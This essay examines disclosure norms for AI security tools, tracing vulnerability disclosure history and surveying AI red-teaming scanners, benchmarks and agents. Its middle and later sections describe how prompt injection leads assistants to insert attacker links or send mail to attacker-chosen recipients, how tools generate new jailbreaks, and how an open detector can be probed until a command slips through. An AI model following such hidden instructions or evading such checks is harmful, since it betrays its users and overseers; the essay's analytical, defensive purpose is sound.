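# Should AI security tools leave out undisclosed vulnerabilities? Disclosure norms and the publication of known attacks

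## What does it mean for an AI security tool to exclude zero-days?

An AI security tool is a program that uses AI to test or guard computer systems, or that tests or guards AI systems themselves. Some of these tools attack chatbots and AI assistants, with the owner's consent, so that the owner can repair them. Others use AI to break into ordinary software, also with consent, and some only measure or detect attacks. All of them contain attacks, descriptions of attacks or the means of making them, and anyone who downloads the tool gets these too. Many makers therefore promise that their tool contains no zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, and that it uses only attacks that are already public. This promise is the known-attacks-only rule. How much the rule excludes depends on what "zero-day", "attack" and "public" mean, and people in security use all three words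 loosely.

### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. For example, if a web shop doesn't check who is requesting an order, one customer can see another's orders, and the missing check is a vulnerability. An exploit is the working code, input or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Someone who knows about the missing check may still need skill to write a request that retrieves the orders. A patch is the vendor's correction, which users receive as an update.

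The "zero" in zero-day is the number of days the vendor has had to work on a fix. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* explains that a zero-day becomes an n-day once it is public. An n-day usually has a patch, but many users will not have installed it yet, so attackers still find n-days useful.

That is the strict sense of the word, but reference works depart from it. NIST's *zero day attack*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, requires only that the vulnerability be "previously unknown", without saying to whom. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces a US government commission's wording, "unknown or undisclosed". *Threat Definition*, a glossary from the security company Trend Micro, defines a zero-day as a disclosed but unpatched vulnerability, which is close to the opposite of the strict sense. CERT/CC, a centre that helps researchers and vendors handle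 vulnerability reports, tried to clarify the terms in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, which lists three definitions each for "zero day vulnerability", "zero day exploit" and "zero day attack". The definitions of an exploit differ over whether it came out before the vendor knew of the flaw, before a fix existed, or before the public knew. CERT/CC points out that two people can agree that a case is a zero-day without noticing that they define the word differently.

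The choice of definition matters quite a lot for a toolmaker's promise. Suppose a tool includes an exploit that has been on the web for a month while the vendor still has no patch. The tool ships a zero-day under Trend Micro's definition but not under the strict one. Now suppose the tool includes a flaw that a researcher reported to the vendor in confidence last week. The vendor knows about the flaw, so it isn't a zero-day in the strict sense, but it is still undisclosed, and including it breaks the other half of the promise, which is to use only public attacks. The strict definition fits the promise best because it covers only the flaws that nobody can be working to fix yet.

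A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct techniques, though either can aid the other. Some catalogues also count hostile text that a user types directly into the chat as prompt injection, and call the hidden kind "indirect".

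Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team plays both hostile attackers and ordinary users who cause a failure by accident. Much of that work is repetitive, so red teams automate it. In a scanner for AI systems, a single automated test is called a probe, and it usually consists of a set of attack inputs and a check on the system's output.

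### The tools that come with the promise

Scanners for AI systems are the simplest case. A scanner sends probes to a chatbot or assistant and records which ones succeed. PyRIT, the open-source framework that Bullwinkel and colleagues use at Microsoft, helps red teams automate attacks in this way. A scanner that excludes zero-days contains only attacks that have already appeared in public, and somebody could in principle check this by reading each attack in its files.

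Inspecting the files of an AI agent that tests ordinary software does not settle whether it excludes zero-days. An agent here is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reacting to the results. It devises attacks as it works, so its maker can promise something about the targets and the conditions of use, but much less about which attacks it will produce. *Ulysses* (2026) presents such an agent for web applications. The test set included open-source programs with publicly known vulnerabilities but no complete, working public exploit, and the agent had to write one.

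Benchmarks and detectors are built from attack examples. The benchmark *ExploitGym* (2026) measures whether AI agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, and it takes its material from public sources such as the Chromium browser's bug tracker. A detector needs examples to recognise attacks. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) presents a program that compares each action of an AI agent with patterns of dangerous behaviour before the action runs, and says that the work exposes no zero-days. A detector's pattern may be much vaguer than an exploit and still work, so detectors can avoid exposing zero-days more easily than the other tools can.

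### What the public catalogues contain

By "publicly documented", makers often mean that the attack appears in one of a few catalogues. The catalogues differ greatly in how close their entries come to a usable attack.

The CVE catalogue lists individual vulnerabilities in products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require each record to name at least one product that is or may be affected, state the type of vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to at least one public reference. A record need not include an exploit. It must not be the first public disclosure of the flaw, so its existence is good evidence that some information was already public. It is not good evidence of a fix, because under the rules CNAs are to assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists.

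MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour. Its entries describe methods, most of which apply to many products. In the usual vocabulary, as given by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a tactic is a high-level stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance; a technique is a method for achieving something at that stage; and a procedure is the exact steps that reproduce the attack. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, as well as records of the groups and software behind real attacks. A related term, attack pattern, means a general description of how a kind of attack works, without a ready exploit for a named product. As MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes, such patterns come from close study of particular exploits, so someone has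 already removed the details an attacker could use directly.

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entries can be quite general. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes the technique in three paragraphs, without a sample attack. It says that an attacker may craft inputs that make a language model ignore its original instructions, that the inputs may arrive directly or through another data source, and that the effects can last through a session. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains how ATLAS grades the evidence for its techniques. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. A technique can therefore be in the catalogue, and count as public, before any criminal has tried it. The boundary between public and undisclosed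 attacks also shifts as ATLAS adds techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of a joint project with industry, and a switch to monthly releases.

The non-profit foundation OWASP publishes ranked lists of risks, which are broader still. According to OWASP (2026), each of the ten entries in its 2026 list for applications built on language models includes explanations, attack scenarios and countermeasures. The scenarios are short stories. In one from the previous edition, in OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a user asks for a summary of a web page whose hidden instructions cause a private conversation to leak.

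Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's 2026 top ten for LLMs, but it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking, and a set of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases counted for the rest. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a database. That is plausible, but practitioners might also overrate the threat. Either way, a tool built only from attacks in incident databases would hardly test the risk its customers fear most.

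### Degrees of "publicly known"

An attack can be public in one respect and secret in another. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* describes a vulnerability by six yes-or-no facts: whether the vendor knows, whether a fix is ready, whether users have installed it, whether the public knows, whether an exploit is public, and whether anyone has observed attacks. The vendor must know before a fix can be ready, and the fix must be ready before users can install it, so the first three facts allow only four combinations. The other three can each go either way, so the model has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states.

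Five degrees are enough for judging a tool. An imaginary assistant called Letterbox, for example, summarises its user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing instructions that the user does not see. The model processes them with the rest of the email and includes a link of the scammer's choosing in the summary. Bullwinkel and colleagues give nearly the same example. They explain that the attack works because language models often have trouble distinguishing the system's instructions from the user's data.

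At the first degree, only the general class of vulnerability is documented. Anyone can read in ATLAS that language models may follow instructions in text they were only supposed to process. This applies to Letterbox and every rival product, and it gives the scammer little more than an idea.

At the second, somebody describes a technique. For example, a conference talk explains that attackers can use text hidden from the user to make an email assistant put a harmful link in its summary. The scammer now knows what kind of attack to try, but still has to find wording that gets through Letterbox's filters and that Letterbox will follow.

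In the third degree, a working exploit is public and no fix exists. A researcher posts a complete message that works against the current version of Letterbox, and anyone can copy it without skill. CERT/CC counts an exploit as public when others could reproduce it from what is available, and says that adding the code to a commonly available exploit tool is enough. A toolmaker can therefore move an attack to this degree by including it in a released tool.

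At the fourth degree, a fix exists. For example, the vendor might stop Letterbox from putting links in its summaries. At the fifth, the fix is widely installed. If Letterbox runs on the vendor's servers, the fifth degree can follow the fourth almost immediately, because the vendor can switch the fix on for everyone at once and doesn't have to tell the public. If companies run Letterbox on their own machines, those that are slow to install the fix stay exposed for weeks to an attack that anyone can now look up.

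Real cases do not always follow these steps in order. A vendor may finish its patch before anyone has written an exploit. Some flaws never reach the last step, because the vendor has gone out of business or nobody knows how to repair them. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities are unrepairable. If Letterbox's vendor merely blocks the one published message, a reworded message may well succeed, so the scammer is back at the second degree and has to search for one that works. Sinha and colleagues propose treating such a flaw as a class of vulnerabilities, and each specific implementation of the attack as a separate vulnerability.

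### Three readings of the rule

"Only known attacks" can mean that the tool introduces no new class of attack, so a scanner could include any prompt injection, however original. It can also mean that the tool uses only published techniques, though its maker may write new attack inputs that apply them. Or it can mean that the tool contains no new working exploits, only attacks that others could already have copied. A scanner that strictly followed this last reading would have to take its attack texts from publications, and vendors may have blocked many of those long ago.

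Whether *Ulysses* excluded zero-days depends on whether the term covers new exploits for known vulnerabilities. The agent worked only on disclosed vulnerabilities, but it wrote exploits that had not been public before. Its makers reported every one privately to the maintainers of the affected software, apparently because they thought a new exploit for an old flaw needed careful handling. *ExploitGym* promises to withhold any "previously unknown vulnerabilities and exploitation techniques" its tests turn up until a patch is available or 90 days have passed.

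None of the readings is the same as "no zero-days" in the strict sense. Most new flaws in ordinary software are of familiar types, and familiar techniques work on them. The web shop's missing check is an old kind of mistake, but it is still a zero-day if nobody has told the shop about it. A tool could exploit it and still satisfy both of the looser readings.

| What the tool contains | No new class | No new technique | No new working exploit | Zero-day in the strict sense? |
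|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of a published exploit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| A new exploit for a published vulnerability | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded | No |
| An exploit for an unreported flaw of a familiar type | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded | Yes |
| A working attack that hides instructions in a new way | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Arguable, since the vendor knows the class |
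| A working attack of an entirely new class | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |

A maker who wants to exclude the third row but keep the second has to add the condition that the vendor already knows of every specific flaw the tool exploits. None of the readings includes this condition.

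## How did security researchers come to warn vendors before publishing?

A toolmaker who follows the known-attacks-only rule lets someone else decide when an attack becomes public. Usually the researcher who found the flaw decides, and by custom warns the vendor before publishing. This custom grew out of a long dispute over how much to publish and when.

### From CERT to Bugtraq

In November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, infected about 6,000 computers on the early internet, according to Claims Journal (2015). Two researchers at DARPA, the US defence research agency, spent 72 hours answering questions and coordinating the universities trying to stop it. They then recommended a permanent team, which became the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). Communications of the ACM dates its founding to 14 November, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software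 Engineering Institute. Its coordination centre is called CERT/CC. DARPA (1988) announced that CERT would respond to emergencies and also serve as a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities, since no single organisation could keep enough experts of its own.

According to Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the institute's magazine, most of the incidents CERT/CC handled at first came from lax password policies and failure to apply known fixes rather than from secret flaws.

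The best-known account comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who wrote in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 2001) that people who found a flaw in those years reported it quietly to the vendor or to CERT. CERT checked the report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was available. Because CERT waited for a fix, a vendor could avoid publication by never producing one. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

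Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure and published what they found, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. The computer press reported the flaws, and vendors hurried to patch them. Attackers read the same lists and used them to build exploits.

Schneier advocated full disclosure and gives no figures for any of this, but a later account agrees with his. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for undiscovered flaws in widely used software, reports that its researchers had let vendors set the timing for over a decade before the team existed, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Project Zero also has a policy to defend, but its complaint is based on its researchers' own experience.

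### Rain Forest Puppy's five days

In *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000), a message to Bugtraq, the hacker rain forest puppy wrote that vendors, for their part, either protested that researchers never gave them a chance or appealed to an unwritten rule about advance notice. So he wrote down the rule he would follow himself and invited others to copy or change it. Four months later, in *RFPolicy v2.0* (2000), he announced a version that was less strict about time and stricter about communication.

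Under rain forest puppy's *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), the researcher emails the vendor, who has five working days to reply but can take longer to fix the flaw. The vendor must then send a status update at least every five working days, and the researcher should delay publishing as long as the vendor cooperates and has good reasons for needing more time. If the vendor stops responding, the researcher may publish. The researcher is supposed to help reproduce the problem, and the vendor is supposed to credit the researcher for the discovery. Ideally they announce the flaw and the fix together. The policy strongly discourages payment, because a request for money could look like extortion.

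It tells vendors, in a friendly but blunt tone, that they have no right to notice and that the researcher is doing them a favour. Rain Forest Puppy also thought that anyone who published should publish everything, because a vague warning sets other people looking for the flaw, and they may not wait for a patch.

CERT/CC changed its own practice in the same year. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish reported vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish sooner if there were serious threats or attacks already under way, or later if a flaw required a change to an established standard.

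CERT/CC set a deadline for vendors, but it still refused to publish exploit code, according to ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000). Government Technology quotes its reason, which was that few people benefit from published exploits compared with the number harmed by attackers who use them.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline. The centre argues there that large organisations already find the deadline hard to meet, and that without a trustworthy channel for disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they must publish on their own to make the vendor act.

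### The dispute over "information anarchy"

The quarrel came to a head in the autumn of 2001, after a year of destructive worms. Scott Culp ran Microsoft's security response centre. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, attacked the publication of step-by-step instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Complex software will always contain vulnerabilities, so it matters how people handle them.
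2. Five recent worms, among them Code Red and Nimda, all used flaws for which somebody had published instructions. They used the published techniques too, and in some cases the same code and file names.
3. Administrators don't need the instructions. They need a patch or a workaround, and can apply either without knowing how the attack works.
4. Publication doesn't frighten users into patching. Patches for these flaws had existed before the worms, some for as long as a year, and few people had installed them.

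Culp concluded that researchers should tell the vendor, work with it until a patch is ready, and then publish only which products the flaw affects, what damage it could do and how users can protect themselves.

Schneier replied in his newsletter the following month. He objected to the second premise because attackers have sometimes shared a flaw for months or years before the vendor heard of it, so the researcher who publishes it is not always the first to know. He answered the third by arguing that details are useful to people other than administrators. A vendor can dismiss a vague report as theoretical, but demonstration code proves that the flaw is real and lets outsiders check whether the patch works. His example was Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's encryption for digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical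 and said the system was secure, and a prospective buyer could not tell whom to believe. Schneier accepted the fact stated in the fourth premise but blamed it on the number and poor quality of patches.

His own argument was about incentives:

1. A vulnerability exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and attackers may already know of it.
2. Fixing flaws costs vendors effort, and the market does not punish them for insecure products.
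3. Under secrecy, vendors left flaws open for years. Since full disclosure became the norm, they have fixed them quickly.

Therefore, researchers should publish the details, after giving the vendor a few weeks' notice.

Culp's essay already contained the best answer to this. The worms struck after the vendors had released patches, so in those cases the published instructions could not pressure vendors and could only hurt people who were slow to update. Schneier conceded part of the point. He pictured the danger from a flaw as a curve over time and called the area under it the "window of exposure". He said the curve climbs as more people learn of the flaw, and jumps by orders of magnitude when somebody writes an automatic tool, because attackers then need no skill. He called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical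 systems that nobody can easily fix.

Culp and Schneier agreed more than their language suggests. Both wanted researchers to tell the vendor first, and neither wanted ready-made attacks handed to teenagers. They disagreed about demonstration code and about what should happen when a vendor doesn't produce a fix, which Culp's essay doesn't address. I think most readers would agree that Schneier has the better argument on the second question, because without a deadline the vendor chooses the date and has the least reason to hurry. On demonstration code, the worms Culp cites are evidence against Schneier's position. They show that attackers copied published work, although they can't show that the same people would have failed without it.

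### How coordinated disclosure works

These disputes led to the practice of coordinated disclosure. Suppose a researcher finds the web shop's missing check in software that runs thousands of shops. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the phases that would follow.

The researcher first sends the vendor a report with enough detail to reproduce the problem. If the researcher can't find the right contact, or the same flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks it. Some reports are wrong, or describe a flaw that the vendor is already repairing. The vendor then ranks a valid report against the others that are waiting.

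Meanwhile, both sides keep the flaw secret, which is called an embargo. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties are told and as the embargo goes on, and that if one person can find a flaw, so can somebody else. If attackers start using the flaw, there is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

During the embargo, the vendor writes and tests a patch, and the researcher confirms that it works. They then publish, preferably together, an explanation of the flaw and what to do about it. The flaw is now an n-day, and the web shops still have to install the patch.

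A vendor may never answer, or may stop answering halfway through. CERT/CC's *Somebody Stops Replying* advises researchers to assume at first that the vendor is busy and to keep trying. Researchers should still warn the vendor before publishing, perhaps with a draft of the announcement, which sometimes reveals a technical misunderstanding. If a vendor answers but refuses to fix the bug, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the refusal, reasoning that a bug the vendor doesn't regard as a security problem needs no secrecy.

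People use "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in two senses. Project Zero has used it for the practice it abandoned, in which the vendor always chooses the publication date. CERT/CC uses it for its own process, which has a deadline. This wider sense is now common, and it includes Project Zero's current policy.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero made the fixed deadline hard for vendors to ignore. Other organisations already had deadlines. Google (2015) cites 45 days at CERT, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at ZDI, a programme that handles reports from outside researchers. Google called its own 90-day deadline a middle course. It added a 14-day grace period for vendors who had scheduled a patch just after the deadline, and promised to apply the same rule to its own products.

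Vendors mostly met the deadline. Of the first 154 Project Zero bugs that vendors fixed, they fixed 85% within 90 days, and the share kept rising. Willis (2020), writing for the team, put it at 97.7%. By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch.

These figures are good evidence that vendors can fix most serious flaws within three months if they have to, but weaker evidence about security as a whole. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

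Even with a deadline, researchers still had to decide when to release the technical details of a flaw after its repair. In 2020 Project Zero tried publishing on day 90 in every case, even if the vendor had fixed the flaw on day 20. It hoped vendors would patch early so that users had the rest of the period to install the update. Vendors didn't speed up much, and kept objecting that details came out before most users had the patch.

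Willis (2021) therefore announced a "90 + 30" policy. A vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, Project Zero waits 30 days after the patch before publishing the details. Otherwise, it publishes them as soon as the 90 days end. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. The grace period remains, but each day a vendor uses shortens the 30-day wait by a day. If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor has 7 days to patch it instead of 90.

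Willis acknowledged that the extra month makes defenders' work harder. Without the details, they have more trouble judging how urgent a patch is, testing whether it works, or writing rules that detect the attack. Project Zero believes the delay hinders attackers less, because they can study the patch to find out what it fixed.

In July 2025, Project Zero began naming the vendor and product and giving the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. This notice was meant to alert companies whose products contain other companies' components, since a fix can exist for some time before they include it (Willis, 2025). Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure but worried that a warning that did not indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google gains when its team damages confidence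 in competitors' products. Project Zero has since dropped the extra month and scheduled shorter deadlines from February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*.

### Scanners, frameworks and exploit packs

Toolmakers faced the same choices, since releasing a tool can publicise an attack as effectively as posting it to a mailing list. In *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it* (1993), Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema had already argued for looking at one's own network as an intruder would. Two years later they released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which scanned a network for weaknesses. Venema (1995), in *satan*, described it as a program that recognised several common security problems, reported them without exploiting them, and offered a tutorial on each type.

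SATAN was thus a cautious tool that included only known attacks, but its release still caused alarm. The Oakland Tribune, as quoted by the publisher O'Reilly, compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. Farmer and Venema had planned to release the program in stages. According to the schedule in *Summary*, a post to a mailing list for system administrators, selected expert sites would get it in February 1995 and selected major sites in March, when the public would get only the documentation. The public got the program on 5 April. CERT/CC examined a pre-release copy and issued an advisory about it. Defenders therefore had some time to prepare, much as they do when a vendor patches before publication. In 2001, Schneier wrote that people had vilified Farmer for a kind of program that had since become an ordinary commercial product.

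Culp approved of a scanner that tests without doing damage and that only a legitimate administrator can use. He thought it better not to build a tool that could not be limited in this way. That is stricter than the known-attacks-only rule, because it would exclude many attacks that are already public. Schneier thought that most tools have good and bad uses, and that the difference between a good tool and a bad one is sometimes only marketing. When in doubt, he preferred to let defenders have them.

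Metasploit, which the researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003, went well beyond SATAN. It is an open framework with a library of working exploits, so its users can break into a system rather than infer from a scan that someone could. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009. Rapid7's standard procedure for flaws it learns of before publication is to keep them confidential at first, tell CERT/CC after 15 days and publish after 60, with reasonable extensions (Rapid7, 2022). If the software's maintainer publishes earlier, so does Rapid7. Anyone can read a Metasploit exploit, so adding one for such a flaw before publication would break that confidentiality.

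The procedure does not require a patch before publication, and Metasploit's developers have not always waited for one. In August 2012, they added an exploit for a Java flaw a few days before Oracle released the patch. Attackers were already using the flaw and the attack was public, but vulnerable users had no update to install.

Other companies sold exploits for flaws that were not public. Immunity, a security company, made a commercial testing framework called CANVAS, and outside firms sold packs of additional exploits for it. One pack, VulnDisco, included exploits for flaws that its Russian maker, Intevydis, had not reported to the vendors. In early 2010 Intevydis announced that the pack contained an attack on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, learned of the supposed flaw from the announcement but didn't know what it was, so it couldn't fix it even though paying customers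 already had the attack. Mozilla received the details in March and released a fix the same month.

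## What do AI security tools ship, and what do their makers promise?

Most makers of AI security tools promise to leave out undisclosed vulnerabilities, which are what VulnDisco's customers bought, but the contents of their tools vary widely. One tool has more than a thousand working exploits, another has seven descriptions of attacks, and several include a program that writes new attacks each time it runs.

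### Ready-made exploits and described patterns

TermiAgent is an AI agent for penetration testing, which means authorised break-ins to ordinary computer systems. Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shell or Nothing*, state that it attacks only vulnerabilities with a public CVE record, generates no new exploits and uses no zero-days. This is close to the known-attacks-only rule in its strictest reading, which allows no new working exploits.

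To build the collection, Mai and colleagues selected 31,332 vulnerabilities that might let an attacker run code on someone else's machine from 228,139 CVE records dated 2015 to 2025. They searched GitHub for exploits, dropped those that target Windows or need a person at the screen, and kept 2,185 repositories covering 694 vulnerabilities. Much of this code had poor instructions or no standard way to start it, so they used a language model to extract more than ten fields from each repository, such as the programming language, the libraries and the order of steps. The system used these to produce a short manual for the agent and, in most cases, a container, which packages everything a program needs to run. This yielded 1,378 ready-to-use exploits, and the agent can also use 1,077 from Metasploit.

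Other people had already published all of these exploits, but in forms that were harder to use. When Mai and colleagues tried one packaged exploit for each of 30 vulnerabilities, 19 worked without manual repair. A promise about zero-days doesn't cover the danger that Schneier saw in easy-to-use attack tools. Mai and colleagues address that danger separately by withholding the agent and its exploits and publishing only their benchmark, a set of 510 simulated machines built around 30 known vulnerabilities.

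AgentTrust, Yang's program for checking an AI agent's actions before they run, contains far less that an attacker could use. It looks for seven chains of actions that seem harmless one at a time, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. Yang concedes that the seven chains amount to a short catalogue of ways to abuse an agent, but published them with the rest of the code. Yang argues that ATT&CK and standard testing manuals already describe all seven, and that publishing them gives a detector to defenders who can't afford a red team.

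The first reason is convincing, because an attacker learns very little from a pattern this general. The second is still unproven for the chains themselves. When Yang switched off the component that detects them, accuracy didn't change on either of two test sets, because both sets present actions one at a time. An attacker would probably learn more from the rest of the package, which includes the complete rules and a list of the disguised commands that the detector tends to miss. Someone could also run AgentTrust on their own computer and try commands until one got through. A closed detector would make that slower, and its owner might notice the attempts.

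### Scanners that write their own attacks

The open-source scanner garak tests language models and chatbots. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) modelled it on Nmap, which finds the machines on a network by sending them data and analysing the replies. Each garak probe targets one kind of failure, and a separate detector checks the output for it.

One probe, for instance, tests whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist. This is a security problem because an attacker can register the invented name and put malicious code there, and anyone who follows the model's advice will then install it. The test runs in four steps:

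1. The probe sends the model requests for programming help.
2. garak records each reply and passes it to the detector.
3. The detector looks up the recommended packages in a public index.
4. If a package isn't there, the detector counts a hit, and garak saves the prompt and the reply in a log.

The final report lists the most successful probes first.

Most failures are harder to check than a missing package. For jailbreaks that ask a model to play an unrestricted character, the detector searches the reply for telltale phrases. For toxic or misleading answers, it uses classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. Derczynski and colleagues warn that a phrase search catches only the failure it was written for, and that recognising failures automatically is still a hard, unsolved problem. A report can therefore show no failures because the detector missed a successful attack.

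Most of garak's probes at its launch came from published research or from attacks people had already seen in use. But garak can also produce attacks that no one has recorded. Two of the published jailbreak methods it includes are search procedures that generate new attack text for the model the user is testing. Another module uses a small language model, trained on conversations in which people had provoked toxic replies, to generate prompts for the target and adapt to its answers. This module drew toxic replies from all seven models that Derczynski and colleagues tested, at rates from 1% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for the older open model OPT 6.7B. Users can retrain the small model on the successes from their own scans.

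Tools generate attacks because fixed ones become less useful as tests over time. Developers train their models to resist published prompts, so scores on those prompts rise even if the models remain vulnerable to slightly different attacks. A scanner that followed the strictest reading of the rule would therefore give increasingly reassuring but less meaningful results. Mozilla's 0DIN scanner goes further than garak by including attacks that are not yet public.

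Microsoft's PyRIT has a similar mixture. It comes with sets of prompts, converters that rewrite or encode them, and scorers that evaluate the replies. It also automates published strategies in which one model keeps revising its messages until another complies. So both scanners satisfy the rule if it requires only that the techniques be published, but not on its strictest reading.

RedCodeAgent (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses known techniques to attack coding assistants that write and run programs. It can choose among several published jailbreak methods and a tool that suggests different code with the same effect. After each attempt, it receives a report on what the assistant did in a sealed test environment, and it stores successful attacks for later use.

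Guo and colleagues ran 810 test cases against each of two coding agents. In 82 cases on one agent and 78 on the other, RedCodeAgent succeeded where every comparison method had failed, including published jailbreaks used one at a time. The researchers count these as newly discovered vulnerabilities. The code and data are on GitHub. RedCodeAgent's memory was empty when the experiments began, so someone inspecting the program then would have found only familiar methods. By the end, the memory contained attacks that nobody had published.

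*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) is a benchmark for prompt injection through workplace services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each of its 215 scenarios has a harmless user request, a type of attack and a definition of success. An attacking model writes new hidden instructions for every run and revises them if they fail. Dingeto and Leeney tested eight models, and the attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are high partly because the benchmark includes only scenarios that had already worked, at least partially, against Claude Haiku 4.5.

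They write that their attacks are based on documented incidents, including data leaks through Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack's AI assistant, and add no capability beyond what others have described. They also write that they target a "sharper class of attack" than the usual benchmarks do. Their hidden instructions exploit gaps in what the user authorised rather than openly telling the agent to disobey. For instance, if the user asks for an email without saying where to send it, the instructions supply a recipient. The two statements are compatible if "capability" means a general method, but not if it means a working attack, because the benchmark produces new ones on every run.

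Dingeto and Leeney did not notify any vendors. They reason that the attacks took place in imitation services and that the weakness is common to language-model agents in general. This is reasonable for Gmail and Salesforce, whose software was not at fault. It is less convincing for the companies that make the models, because some models resisted the attacks far better than others.

### Four ways to release a tool

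Deciding which attacks go into a tool is separate from deciding who may have it. Toolmakers have made four main choices about release.

| Release | Examples | What it protects against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open, built on known attacks | garak, PyRIT, AgentTrust, RedCodeAgent | Attackers learning of a flaw before the vendor does | Easy use of known attacks on systems that nobody has fixed |
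| Open code, attack data withheld | AgentRedBench | Developers training models on the test; copying of the prepared attacks | Making similar attacks with the same code |
| Access on request | TermiAgent | Casual misuse by anonymous downloaders | Dishonest applicants, leaks, and rebuilding the tool from the paper |
| Nothing released | Many academic prototypes | Direct reuse by anyone | Rebuilding from the paper; outsiders also cannot check the results |

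The first choice depends most on the known-attacks-only rule, because that rule is the only safeguard against attackers using the tool. Derczynski and colleagues accept that releasing garak may at first help malicious users attack language models more successfully. They expect the balance to shift towards defenders over time, because finding weaknesses tends to make systems safer once people report them, and because published exploits for ordinary software have prompted research into defences. Defences for language models were scarce in 2024, so they thought the field had a lot to gain. They measured neither the early harm nor the later benefit, and their argument holds only if someone reports what the scanner finds. garak can upload its findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public archive, but this does not ensure that the model's maker learns of a weakness before the public does.

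AgentRedBench withholds its scenarios mainly to protect the test. If they were public, developers could train on them, and a model could then score well from memory. Outsiders therefore submit a model or a guard program, and the maintainers run it and send back overall success rates. They never share the attack texts, and for about a fifth of the scenarios, held in reserve, they don't release even individual verdicts. A secondary reason is to prevent misuse. Dingeto and Leeney say that reviewing each submission lets them notice warning signs before they run anything, but an attacker would have little reason to submit anything. The code and service descriptions are open so that defenders can write their own scenarios, which also lets attackers write theirs.

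TermiAgent is available only on request. Applicants must prove their qualifications, pass a review and sign an agreement on responsible use, and they then receive only a limited set of exploits. Mai and colleagues' own experiments give some idea of what this denies an attacker. With one mid-sized open model, TermiAgent took control of 118 of 230 test machines. It still took 83 without the exploits they had packaged from GitHub, but only 39 when they instead removed its method for selecting relevant memories. The program's design thus contributed more than the exploits did, and withholding only the exploits would have left most of its capability publicly available.

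The paper explains that design at length, so a skilled reader could rebuild a good part of it. The rebuilt tool would not need an expensive model, since TermiAgent compromised 137 machines with one small enough to run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. No AI company could refuse or monitor the use of a model run this way.

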